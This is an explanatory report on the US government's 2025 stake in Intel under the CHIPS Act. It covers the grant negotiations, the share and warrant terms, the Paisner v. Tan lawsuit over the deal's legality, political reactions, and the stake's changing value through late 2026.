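# The US Government's 2025 Stake in Intel and Its Relevance to AI Industrial Policy

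## How the government came to demand Intel shares

On 22 August 2025 the American chipmaker Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of about 10%. In return, the Commerce Department agreed to release $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded to Intel before Donald Trump returned to office.

Congress had funded those grants as subsidies for making chips in the United States, and Intel's main grant contract did not entitle the government to any stock. The demand for shares came later, partly because of Intel's own troubles and partly because the government paid the money in instalments, which a new administration could hold back.

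### Foundries, Taiwan and Intel's decline

For most of the industry's history, chip companies designed and made their own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) separated the two jobs by operating as a foundry, a business that manufactures chips designed by other companies. This allowed for "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factories, such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

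This division of labor suits the most advanced, or "leading-edge," chips, which have the smallest and densest circuits. A factory for them costs tens of billions of dollars and falls behind within a few years. A company that makes only its own designs has to fill the factory alone, while a foundry can spread the cost over many customers, and its engineers get more practice with each new customer's chips. TSMC pulled ahead this way and kept most of its advanced production in Taiwan, so the chips Nvidia designs in California are usually made there. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war or blockade could cut off the supply.

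Intel held on to the older model. Richard Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) gives the account of an Intel shareholder suing the company's directors, but the outline is not in dispute. Intel was the world's largest chip manufacturer for more than two decades but had lost that place to TSMC by 2017. It also declined to supply the chips for Apple's iPhone and, in 2017, to invest in OpenAI. In 2021, Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, finally announced that Intel would open its own foundry and also buy some manufacturing from other foundries.

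The plan needed enormous investment before it could earn anything. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Days after Intel CEO meets with Trump*, reported that Intel's shares lost 60% of their value in 2024, the sharpest fall in its history; the company had missed the market for AI chips, and its foundry was struggling to win major clients. Intel reported a loss of $16.6 billion for the third quarter alone. Gelsinger left in early December. Intel called his departure a retirement, but Lichtenberg writes that the board ousted him.

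He was succeeded in March 2025 by Lip-Bu Tan, a venture capitalist who had run Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Tan had resigned from Intel's board in August 2024, reportedly out of frustration with the company's bloated workforce and bureaucracy. More Than Moore (2025), a newsletter on the chip industry, reported that he aimed to cut the workforce to 75,000, from 96,000 at the end of June, and was halting planned factories in Germany and Poland. He also slowed construction in Ohio, where Intel had announced a $20 billion plant in 2022. In July, Intel (2025) reported flat second-quarter revenue of $12.9 billion and a loss of 67 cents a share, much of it from $1.9 billion in restructuring charges. Intel was therefore short of both money and customers when the government demanded shares.

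Intel's condition mattered to Washington because of the company's role in American chipmaking. In announcing the deal, Intel (2025) described itself as the only company that both researches and manufactures leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in the United States. It was the only American company able to develop the next generation of manufacturing technology at home, although the country did not depend on it alone for advanced-chip factories, since TSMC had by then committed $165 billion to manufacturing there.

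Four former Intel directors told Fortune in August 2025 that the desire for an independent, American-based manufacturer of leading-edge chips had motivated the CHIPS Act. They wanted Intel to spin off its foundry, with capital from its customers and the government. Craig Barrett, a former Intel chief executive, estimated in the same magazine that Intel needed about $40 billion in cash to be competitive, which was roughly the Act's entire budget for factory grants. He thought the government was unlikely to provide it. The $8.9 billion in the August deal was less than a quarter of his figure, and Intel had already expected to receive all of it.

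### The grants

The CHIPS Act became law on 9 August 2022 and provides more than $52 billion in grants, loan guarantees and other support for making semiconductors in the United States. Of this, $39 billion was for grants to narrow the cost gap between American and foreign factories, according to *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Intel had lobbied for the law, and President Biden singled out Gelsinger, his guest at the 2022 State of the Union address, while urging Congress to pass it. Intel became the law's largest single beneficiary.

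Most of Intel's money came through the direct funding agreement, a contract with the Commerce Department. They had signed non-binding terms in March 2024 for up to $8.5 billion. The final award in November was for up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024). To receive the money, Intel had to reach a construction milestone, submit a request and wait for the department to pay. If Intel failed to complete a project by a set date, the department could suspend payments or cancel part of the award. The government also had some rights to reclaim money and to share in profits.

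In September 2024, the Commerce and Defense departments announced a separate award, Secure Enclave, for making chips for defense and intelligence use. Intel is the only company to have received a Secure Enclave award. The first announcement gave a ceiling of $3 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government's investment* (2025) gives the later figure of $3.2 billion. The terms are secret, and Intel refused Paisner's request for the documents on grounds of confidentiality. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon pulls out of Intel's $3.5 billion CHIPS Act grant*, the Pentagon was originally going to pay $2.5 billion of a planned $3.5 billion, but it withdrew and expected Commerce to cover the gap. This left Commerce responsible for paying for both of Intel's awards.

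By 28 June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion under the direct funding agreement and had requested a further $850 million for completed work, which Commerce had not paid. The common description of the $8.9 billion as money the government owed Intel is too simple. About $5.7 billion of it was the unpaid remainder of the direct funding agreement, and Intel had billed for only $850 million of that. Most of the rest depended on future construction, and Intel was slowing work at its largest new site. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, whose conditions nobody outside the deal has seen.

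### How promised money became leverage

Intel's managers at first saw little danger in the change of president. In December 2024 David Zinsner, the chief financial officer and interim co-chief executive, told an investor conference that the contract was "ironclad" and that Intel was probably a third of the way through its milestones. He acknowledged that the new administration might want some adjustment and said Intel would work with it.

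On 4 March 2025 Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in a speech to Congress and urged it to get rid of the law. He praised TSMC's $165 billion commitment as proof that companies would build in America without grants. Congress did not repeal the Act, but Trump could change how his officials handled the money without a repeal. On 31 March he signed an order creating the United States Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department. He put it in charge of the staff who ran the CHIPS grants and told it to negotiate "much better deals" than the Biden administration had. Bloomberg reported the same day that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signaled that he could withhold grants the government had already promised.

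Payments to Intel seem to have stopped at about this point. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) dates the hold to March 2025, when Intel had received about $2.2 billion. Intel's own total at the end of June was still $2.2 billion. In its first-quarter report, Intel warned investors that government actions had made the timing of its CHIPS Act payments uncertain.

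Intel's signed contract gave it little protection against this. Intel could have sued for the $850 million, but a suit would have taken years and set the company against the department that controlled the other $8 billion. Every month of delay also hurt Intel, which was laying off a fifth of its staff, but did not hurt the government. Lutnick said on CNBC in the week of the deal that the government would deliver the money Biden had committed and get equity for it.

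### August 2025

The immediate trigger was a letter about Tan's business ties to China. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, sent it on 5 August to Frank Yeary, the chairman of Intel's board. Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly controlled dozens of Chinese companies and held stakes in hundreds of Chinese manufacturing and chip firms, at least eight of which had reported links to the Chinese military. He also raised the case of Cadence, which had recently pleaded guilty to illegally selling products to a Chinese military university while Tan ran the company. Given these concerns, Cotton asked whether Intel could meet the security obligations that came with its CHIPS Act grant.

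Cotton's letter became public on 6 August. The next day Trump posted that Tan was "highly conflicted" and had to resign immediately. He later confirmed that the letter had prompted the post.

Tan met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at the White House on 11 August. Afterwards Trump called the meeting "very interesting", praised Tan's "amazing story" and dropped his demand that Tan resign. In a later account printed by the Wall Street Journal, Trump said he had told Tan that the United States should have 10% of Intel, and that Tan had said he would consider it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker* that Trump put it more bluntly on the day of the signing, saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

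Intel's board met on 14 August with lawyers from Skadden, Arps. Paisner objects that Skadden was a poor choice to advise Intel against the administration, because the firm had promised the administration $100 million in free legal work that spring. Bloomberg broke the news of a possible government stake that day, and Intel's shares rose as much as 8.9% in late trading. Investors could reasonably have taken the report to mean new capital was coming. Bloomberg then reported that the administration was considering using CHIPS Act funds for at least part of the purchase.

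SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, announced that it would buy $2 billion of newly issued Intel shares. In *The Chip Insider®– Chip Acts*, a commentary for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2025) argues that this "opened the door" for the administration to proceed. SoftBank's investment may have made the government's purchase easier to present as an investment too, but by his own account Trump had asked for the 10% a week before SoftBank's announcement.

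The board met again on 20 August and a third time on 22 August, when it approved the deal. Intel signed and announced the stock agreement the same day. Tan thanked the president and the administration for their confidence in the company, and Lutnick said Intel was excited to have the United States as a shareholder. A few days later, Lutnick released a video in which Tan said he was looking forward to having the United States as a shareholder.

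Trump then wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that he had paid "zero" for Intel and that the stake was worth about $11 billion. Some press reports date the post to the day of the approval, but Paisner, who reproduces it in his complaint, dates it to 25 August, three days after the signing.

### What passed between Commerce and the board

The public knew little about the days between the White House meeting and the signing until November 2026, when WIRED reported on internal Intel notes and board minutes that the court handling Paisner's suit had unsealed. The central figure in these papers is David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. About a week after Tan's visit to the White House, Shapiro made Intel an oral offer under which the government would release the $8.9 billion and receive roughly a tenth of the company's stock.

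On a follow-up call with Zinsner, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that the president expected to announce a deal on these terms that Friday, according to Intel's notes, which WIRED reported and *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) quotes. In a summary of his remarks sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board was free to refuse, but added that a refusal "will have consequences" that he could not predict. He also advised the company to consider the value of having the administration's support, including with customers. This was an inducement as well as a warning, because Intel's foundry could not find enough customers.

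According to the minutes, the directors thought the economic terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but they approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers argue in a motion to dismiss the suit that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Intel and its directors filed the motion on 21 May 2026, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The phrase "in their current form" somewhat supports this argument because it suggests that the directors hoped to change the offer. Quick payment also mattered to a company that had apparently received nothing under its main grant since the spring.

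The size of the stake, however, hardly changed. Trump said he had asked for 10% on 11 August, Shapiro asked for about a tenth the following week, and Intel gave 9.9%. Even the immediate release of funds covered only the $5.7 billion from the direct funding agreement, because the Secure Enclave money remained subject to its own conditions. On this evidence, the board could bargain over when and how the government paid but had little say over the size of the stake.

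Paisner argues that Tan and Trump settled the matter in the White House on 11 August and that the board's approval was "window dressing". Trump's boasts suggest the same, but he says Tan replied that he would consider the idea, which is not an agreement. The unsealed papers fit a slightly different account, in which Tan left the White House with a demand but no settled deal, Zinsner received the terms and the deadline from Shapiro, and the directors gave the only consent that could bind the company. When they gave it, the directors knew that Tan had narrowly kept his job as chief executive and that a Commerce Department lawyer had warned them of unnamed consequences.

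The quotations come from Intel's notes of what Shapiro said. His own account is missing, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered WIRED's questions. But Intel's staff wrote the notes at the time, months before anyone sued, and the notes seem to conflict with the defense Intel's lawyers now offer.

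## The terms of the agreement and the dispute over its legality

The stock agreement turned the rest of Intel's grant money into payment for newly issued shares. The main terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, the notice that a listed American company files with the securities regulator after a major event. The Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel just under $8.87 billion in two parts, and Intel agreed to issue shares in return for each part.

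| Source of the money | Payment | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding agreement, paid at closing | $5.695 billion | 274,583,000 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, paid over time | $3.175 billion | 158,740,000 | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433,323,000 | $20.47 |

The deal closed on 27 August, five days after the signing. Intel received the full $5.695 billion that day and issued the 274,583,000 shares, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August. It placed the other 158,740,000 shares in escrow, and Commerce receives one for every $20 of Secure Enclave money paid to Intel.

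The government's stake is usually given as 9.9%, which is a percentage of the roughly 4.38 billion shares that existed before the deal. It is about 9% of the enlarged company. The parties seem to have settled the size of the stake before the price. At $20 a share, $8.87 billion would have bought about 443 million shares, or 10.1% of the old total, but the slightly higher price at closing reduced this to exactly 9.9%.

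If Intel has not received all the Secure Enclave payments by the end of the program, for whatever reason, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow at no charge and Intel cancels the other half. If Commerce paid none of the $3.175 billion, it would get about 79 million shares, worth some $2 billion at the market price on the day of the signing. If it paid in full, it would get twice as many shares, but its gain after the payment would be only about $0.8 billion at the same price. Counting only the payments and the value of the shares, the government does better by not paying unless Intel's shares trade above $40.

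The calculation leaves out the defense chips the program is meant to produce, and Commerce would break the agreement if it withheld money Intel had earned. But Intel had already spent months waiting for money it had earned under its other grant.

### How much the government paid

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on 22 August. At that price the government's 433 million shares were worth about $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than it had agreed to pay. Intel (2025) presented this in its press release as a discount for American taxpayers. In the filing three days later, it warned shareholders that the discount diluted their holdings. The deal itself may have caused part of the gap, since Intel's shares had jumped on the first reports of a government stake. But the shares were still at $24.61 on 4 September, after the deal had closed, according to Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2025).

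The discount disappears if the price includes the $2.2 billion that Intel had received before the deal. The government's total outlay is then about $11.1 billion, or roughly $25.50 a share, slightly above the market price. That figure is reasonable for judging what taxpayers got for all the government's spending on Intel, but it is less useful as a price for the shares, because the government had paid the $2.2 billion under a contract that gave it no right to shares.

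Trump's claim that the government paid nothing for its shares is right only if the government already owed Intel all of the money. If it owed only the $850 million that Intel had billed, the government paid about $18.50 a share. The rest of the money depended on conditions that Intel had yet to meet, so its value to Intel before the deal depended on how likely Intel was to meet them. If Intel was certain to meet them, Trump was nearly right, and Intel gained only earlier payment and lighter obligations. If Intel was going to miss many of its milestones, the official price of $20.47 is closer to the true one. A good part of the money was probably in doubt, because work was slowing in Ohio.

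### The warrant

Intel also gave Commerce a warrant to buy up to 240,516,150 more shares, or 5% of Intel's shares as enlarged by the deal, at $20 each. Commerce can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. It expires on 27 August 2030, five years after the closing.

This makes it expensive for Intel to give up control of its factories. At the $24.80 market price, Commerce could have bought shares for $1.15 billion less than they were worth, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. At $40 a share, their loss would be $4.8 billion. If Commerce paid cash for all the warrant shares and held all the others, it would own about 13% of the company, and Intel would receive $4.8 billion. But the filing also allows a "cashless" exercise, in which the holder pays nothing and receives fewer shares, equal in value to its gain.

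The terms conflict with the advice of the four former directors, who called that same month for Intel to spin off its foundry. However, they do not give the government a veto. Intel can sell up to 49% of the foundry without triggering the warrant, and it can sell the whole business if its shareholders will bear the cost. The deterrent is also weakest when Intel is failing and would be most likely to want to sell its factories, because a right to buy shares at $20 is worth little if the share price falls below that.

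### Votes and resale

On 19 August, during the talks, Lutnick said that the plan would give the government no governance or voting rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). Under the signed agreement, the government has no board seat or special right to information, but its shares are ordinary common stock and do carry votes. The voting agreement requires Commerce to vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any nominee or proposal that the board does not recommend.

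The government's shares count for the directors in a contest with their critics, whereas non-voting shares would count for neither side. Once Commerce holds all 433 million shares, shareholders who want to replace a director will need about 55% of the remaining votes, even if every shareholder votes. If some don't vote, the challengers will need a larger percentage. Intel acknowledged in its filing that the clause would reduce other shareholders' influence.

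Commerce does not have to cast a vote that would break the law, and it can vote as it likes on three kinds of proposals: those for Intel to breach the agreement or the warrant, those that would seriously impair its ability to carry them out, and those that would end or seriously harm its relationship with the US government. The last category could be broad, since a merger with a foreign company or a retreat from defense work could affect that relationship. The government can also influence Intel without voting. Intel warned investors that the stake, together with the government's power over the laws and regulations affecting the company, might put off possible partners and limit its ability to make deals.

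The government could not sell or transfer its shares before 27 August 2026 without Intel's consent. Since then it has been able to sell only through broadly syndicated offerings, which spread the shares among many buyers and include underwritten sales and government auctions. This prevents Commerce from privately selling the whole block to one buyer, such as a rival chipmaker. Escrowed shares cannot be sold until they are released. Intel registered the shares and the warrant for resale on 5 September 2025, as the agreement required, but this did not require the government to sell.

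### The duties that Intel shed

Besides the money, Commerce gave up several conditions it had placed on Intel. An amendment to the direct funding agreement, signed on the day the deal closed, removed the construction milestones. Intel instead certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion, the full value of the grant, on eligible costs. It no longer had to share cash flow above set thresholds with the government or meet workforce requirements beyond those the law imposed.

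The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2026) that Commerce treated all six of Intel's projects as complete when it amended the award, because Intel had spent enough money. Commerce also no longer asks Intel to report on the milestones it removed. A project can therefore count as complete under the grant while the factory is unfinished. The government gave up its power to penalize unfinished projects in exchange for shares, whose value depends on Intel's overall performance rather than on whether a particular plant opens.

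Some restrictions remain, mostly because the CHIPS Act imposes them on every recipient. Intel may not spend the award on facilities abroad, dividends or share buybacks. It faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. It also may not sell control of the company to prohibited buyers. If Intel breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to demand repayment of some or all of the award, even though it has received shares for most of the money.

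### Paisner v. Tan

The main legal challenge is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Paisner first asked to inspect Intel's records in November 2025. Intel refused, then gave him a limited set of board minutes and questionnaires. On 5 March 2026 he sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court that specializes in corporate disputes. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April. Commerce used a law that lets federal agencies and officers move suits against them out of state courts. Judge Richard G. Andrews has the case, according to Justia.

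Paisner wants the court to declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, release the escrowed shares to Intel, and award damages. He does not propose that Intel return the $5.7 billion, which in his view it had earned or had a right to. Intel might not end up that well off if the court voided the agreement, because the old contract and its milestones could come back into force.

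#### Whether the CHIPS Act allows it

Paisner's broadest claim is that only Congress can authorize the president or an agency to become part-owner of a public company, and that no law, including the CHIPS Act, authorizes the government to buy shares in Intel.

The government filed its own motion to dismiss in May, alongside Intel's. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot, which cites the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The closest wording is in section 4659 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which lists Commerce's additional powers under the Act. It lets the secretary "enter into agreements, including contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and other transactions" that are necessary, "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". The secretary may also "require a person or other entity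 to make payments to the Department" as a condition of support.

This language is broad, and the stock agreement fits parts of it. Intel's filing describes the shares as compensation to the government and as a condition of Commerce's willingness to release the money, which is close to a required payment. Commerce had also sought financial returns before. GAO found that by July 2025 the department had negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of the 40 projects it was then funding.

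But the section does not mention shares, stock or equity. It requires "any funds received" as required payments to go back into the account that paid for the support, which makes sense for cash but little sense for 433 million Intel shares. It also refers to payments required "upon application", whereas Commerce asked for the shares nine months after it signed Intel's grant. The government can reasonably argue that the power to set terms is broad enough to cover equity, but the text gives much less support to its claim that the Act expressly allows the deal.

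Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, calls the administration's reading of federal law "elastic" and welcomes the suit because Congress seems unable to push back. She was a senior Pentagon official for industrial policy from 2023 to 2025, so she is not a neutral observer. She counts about 30 such deals, and Congress's apparent inability to challenge them explains why a private shareholder's case matters so much.

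Intel warned in August 2025 that Congress, the courts or the executive branch might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". The risk was plausible, though companies also list remote ones in such warnings to protect themselves. That same month, Commerce canceled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research center. According to GAO, Commerce said that Natcast's creation had violated federal law and that its agreement with Natcast was therefore void. A later administration could make the same argument about the Intel deal. Paisner also objects that the directors had no legal opinion certifying that the agreement was lawful.

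#### Whether Intel got anything in return

Paisner also argues that Intel gave away its shares for no meaningful consideration. Consideration is what each side gives the other under a contract, and a promise to pay what one already owes usually doesn't count. He cites Trump's boast of having paid zero as an admission and accuses the directors of wasting the company's assets.

The argument is strong for the $850 million that Intel had billed. It is also persuasive for Secure Enclave, where Commerce promised to pay on the program's existing terms and Intel gave up nearly 159 million shares for money it had already been awarded. Intel may have gained something in the program's secret terms, but it mentions no gain in either of its filings.

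The waste argument is weaker for the other $4.8 billion. Intel's lawyers rely on the immediate release of the grants, which was a real benefit because Intel had not met the conditions for that money and still received it within days, free of the milestones and the cash-flow sharing. Paisner replies that Intel had already satisfied much of the direct funding agreement, so the release from its duties was worth little. But by the end of June Intel had received or billed for less than half of the grant. To show waste, a shareholder generally has to prove that no sensible businessperson could have thought the exchange fair, which is hard to prove when Intel needed cash and received $5.7 billion.

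Intel warned that, because it took the money as a share purchase, its business would no longer benefit from the lower future operating costs that grants make possible. It also warned that other governments might ask to convert their own grants into shares.

#### Whether the directors served themselves

Paisner's remaining argument concerns the voting agreement. He says the directors "grabbed the voting power" of the government's shares for themselves, and so gained a protection against challengers that no other shareholder received. The directors could have issued non-voting stock or found another way to neutralize the votes. He brings this claim partly in his own name, because the voting agreement diluted his vote along with those of Intel's other shareholders.

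The directors had a legitimate reason to restrict how the government voted its shares. The president had just demanded their chief executive's resignation, and keeping him from voting a tenth of the company as he pleased served shareholders generally. But non-voting stock would have done that too, without giving the directors a bloc of friendly votes, so the choice of voting stock still needs a defense.

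The claim also bears on whether Paisner can bring the suit. A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf must normally ask its board to act first, unless the directors could not judge the request fairly. Paisner did not ask the board, arguing that most of the directors had approved the deal, feared the administration and benefited from the voting agreement. Eleven of the twelve directors he is suing were on the board in August 2025.

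Stan reports that Andrews is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The hearing will presumably be on the motions to dismiss. In deciding such motions, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Andrews could rule that Paisner should have gone to the board first, which would dispose of most of the case without settling what the CHIPS Act allows. If he lets the illegality claim proceed, the government will have to defend its reading of the Act in full.

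## Support, criticism and results since August 2025

Opinion on the stake crossed party lines. Some of the most left-wing senators agreed with the Trump administration that taxpayers should get shares for their money, while some Republicans thought the government should not own part of Intel. Intel's share price has since risen far above what the government paid, but it has also fallen by more than half from its peak.

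### Supporters and critics

Lutnick argued that Biden had given Intel money for nothing and that taxpayers should get "a piece of the action". Intel made a similar case when it announced the deal, saying it would let the United States "benefit from Intel's long-term business success" alongside the other shareholders.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, supported the stake and had proposed something similar before Trump did. While Congress was debating the CHIPS Act, he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sponsored an amendment that would have required Commerce to take a warrant, shares or senior debt (debt repaid before a company's other debts) in exchange for the Act's money. Congress did not adopt it. The argument for such a rule is that a plain grant lets the company keep the profit even though the public bears the risk. Intel's 2024 contract partly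 addressed this concern through profit-sharing, which Commerce gave up in the August deal.

Warren described the amendment in a letter to Lutnick dated 3 September 2025, which no other senator signed (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She called equity "an important tool in reshoring America's supply chains" but objected that Trump had given Intel billions with "no meaningful strings attached". The old award required Intel to invest over $100 billion in American factories, work closely with unions and generally refrain from share buybacks for five years. She wrote that the new terms left little to stop Intel from moving jobs abroad, dropping its planned factories and resuming buybacks.

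The buybacks have not happened so far. Intel's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 lists none, and the company has paid no dividend since it suspended payments in 2024. Warren had better grounds for concern about the factories. Intel spent about $7.6 billion on property, plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, down from $10.7 billion a year earlier. In April it also paid $14.2 billion to buy back 49% of its Irish factory from the investment firm Apollo, more than the government, SoftBank and Nvidia together had paid for their new shares by the end of 2025. The CHIPS Act bars Intel from spending its award abroad, but the award can free up Intel's other money for use there. In July, however, Intel raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $18 billion to more than $20 billion. It did so for commercial reasons, and the grant no longer obliges it to finish any particular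 plant.

Warren also called Intel "a failing company" and asked what would protect taxpayers if its shares fell. The stock agreement offers no such protection, but neither does a grant, and the government had already awarded this money as a grant.

Her last main objection was that the government had no board seat and had promised to vote with the directors, which she said would "empower and embolden the board". Republican Senators Rand Paul of Kentucky and Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected instead to the government owning part of a private company at all, which Paul regarded as a step toward socialism. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the stake a costly mistake and an affront to American free enterprise.

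The administration could answer Paul and Tillis by pointing to the passive terms that Warren disliked, since a shareholder that has no director and cannot vote freely can hardly run the company. No change to the voting agreement could have satisfied both sides, because Warren wanted the government to use its stake to discipline Intel's management, while the Republicans didn't want it to have a stake at all.

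Passive terms are only a partial answer, because a president can put pressure on a company without the government owning shares in it. Trump demanded Tan's resignation before the government owned any shares in Intel. The stake has since given him a public interest in Intel's share price, which he has talked about often.

### What the stake is worth

The stake's value is usually calculated by multiplying Intel's share price by all 433.3 million shares. On that basis, the stake was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). The latest share price, for 27 November, comes from TechSpot.

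| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares | Gain over $8.87 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 (signing) | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| 10 August 2026 (Intel's share sale) | $95.00 | $41.2 billion | $32.3 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion | $16.0 billion |

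On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The gain had never been that large, even at the record close ten days earlier. The government also could not yet sell its shares without Intel's consent.

Much of the fall came on 30 October, the day after Intel published its third-quarter results. The shares lost 29%, their worst day since 1974, and at one point were down 30.3%, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). The results were fairly good, with revenue up 21% to $16.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). But Intel forecast only $15 billion to $16 billion for the fourth quarter. Its finance chief expected the slump in personal computers to last through at least the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel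 Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

The table includes shares that the government does not yet own. By 27 June 2026 Intel had released nearly 16 million of the 158.7 million escrowed shares, leaving 143 million. The government therefore held about 290 million shares, for which it had paid roughly $6 billion. At $57.40 a share, they were worth $16.7 billion, a gain of about $10.7 billion. The other $5.3 billion of the gain in the table depends on shares that Commerce has not yet paid for.

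Commerce paid for only 13 million of the Secure Enclave shares in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the rest would take another five and a half years. But it no longer has a financial reason to withhold the Secure Enclave money, because Intel now trades above $40. At $57.40 a share, the government would gain about $5.3 billion by paying for the remaining shares, compared with about $4.1 billion if it didn't pay and received half of them for free.

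The government's percentage has fallen because Intel has issued more shares to others. In August 2026 Intel sold 210.5 million shares at $95 to raise $20 billion, and gave the underwriting banks an option on 31.6 million more (Intel, 2026). The new shares add to the 5.04 billion outstanding at the end of June, so the government's 290 million shares are about 5.5% of the company. The familiar figure of 10% is out of date, and the government will own about 8% even if Commerce receives every escrowed share.

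### Why a rising share price produced losses

Intel (2026) reported a net loss of $11 billion, or $2.16 a share, for the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew 25%. Its adjusted figures, which leave out items the company considers unrelated to its core business, showed a profit of 42 cents a share. The escrowed shares account for $2.45 of the difference.

Intel has promised to hand over the escrowed shares for $20 each, whatever they are worth at the time. If the market price is $50, Intel loses $30 on each share, and accounting rules treat that shortfall as a debt. Intel revalues the debt every quarter and records any increase as a loss. Intel confirms in its quarterly filing that changes in the value of the escrowed shares caused a loss of $12.5 billion in the second quarter. The debt grew from $2.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.6 billion on 27 June 2026. The June figure is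 about $109 for each share still in escrow, which implies a market price of about $129.

The 274.6 million shares Intel issued at closing have no such effect. Intel has already delivered them, so it owes nothing on them and does not revalue them.

The loss reflects a real cost to Intel's other shareholders, although no cash left the company when it recorded the loss and the debt shrinks when the share price falls. Investors paid $95 a share in August. At that price, the 143 million shares still in escrow in June would have raised $13.6 billion, but Commerce will pay $2.9 billion for them. The other shareholders bear the difference through dilution. The deal costs them more as the share price rises, and most of the government's profit comes at their expense.

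Europa Press reported that Intel lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months of 2026. The losses on escrowed shares in the first half alone exceeded that, at $13.6 billion. Intel also wrote down its businesses by $3.9 billion for reasons unrelated to the deal, with nearly all of the write-down coming from Mobileye, its driver-assistance subsidiary.

### What caused the recovery

Supporters often treat Intel's recovery as proof that the deal worked. The stake could have helped by supplying cash, reassuring other investors or bringing in customers.

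The cash was useful. Intel's finance chief, Zinsner, said in October 2025 that faster government funding and the investments by Nvidia and SoftBank had strengthened the company's balance sheet (Intel, 2025). But Intel would have had the same $5.7 billion if Commerce had released the grants. By holding the money back for months, the administration had helped to cause the shortage that the payment partly relieved. The sum also looks modest beside the $20 billion that Intel raised from ordinary investors a year later. With the $7 billion from SoftBank and Nvidia, the total comes to almost $33 billion, about a sixth of it from the government. That is not far short of the $40 billion that Craig Barrett thought Intel needed.

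The stake's effect on other investors is harder to judge. SoftBank agreed to pay $23 a share, according to Intel (2025), four days before the government signed, though press reports may have led it to expect a government stake. Nvidia agreed on 15 September to buy 214.8 million shares at $23.28 each, for $5 billion in cash, Converge Digest reported, and the purchase closed in December. Nvidia may have seen government ownership as a sign that the government would not let Intel fail, but it also had a commercial reason to want a second manufacturer, since it depended heavily on TSMC.

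SoftBank and Nvidia both paid more per share than the government's $20.47. At SoftBank's price, the government's $8.87 billion would have bought about 48 million fewer shares, worth $2.7 billion in late November. But most of the government's gain came from the rise in the share price, which also benefited SoftBank and Nvidia. By 27 November, the government's shares were worth 2.8 times what it had agreed to pay, and the other two investors' shares about 2.5 times their cost.

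Customers matter most to the policy's original purpose, and Shapiro had hinted that the administration's support might help with them. In the second quarter of 2026 the foundry earned $293 million from outside customers, up from $22 million a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from Altera, a maker of programmable chips and former Intel subsidiary, whose orders have counted as outside business since Intel sold 51% of it in September 2025. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter reports $139 million in foundry revenue from Altera. The foundry's total outside revenue that quarter was about $174 million, which leaves about $35 million without Altera, barely above the $31 million of a year earlier.

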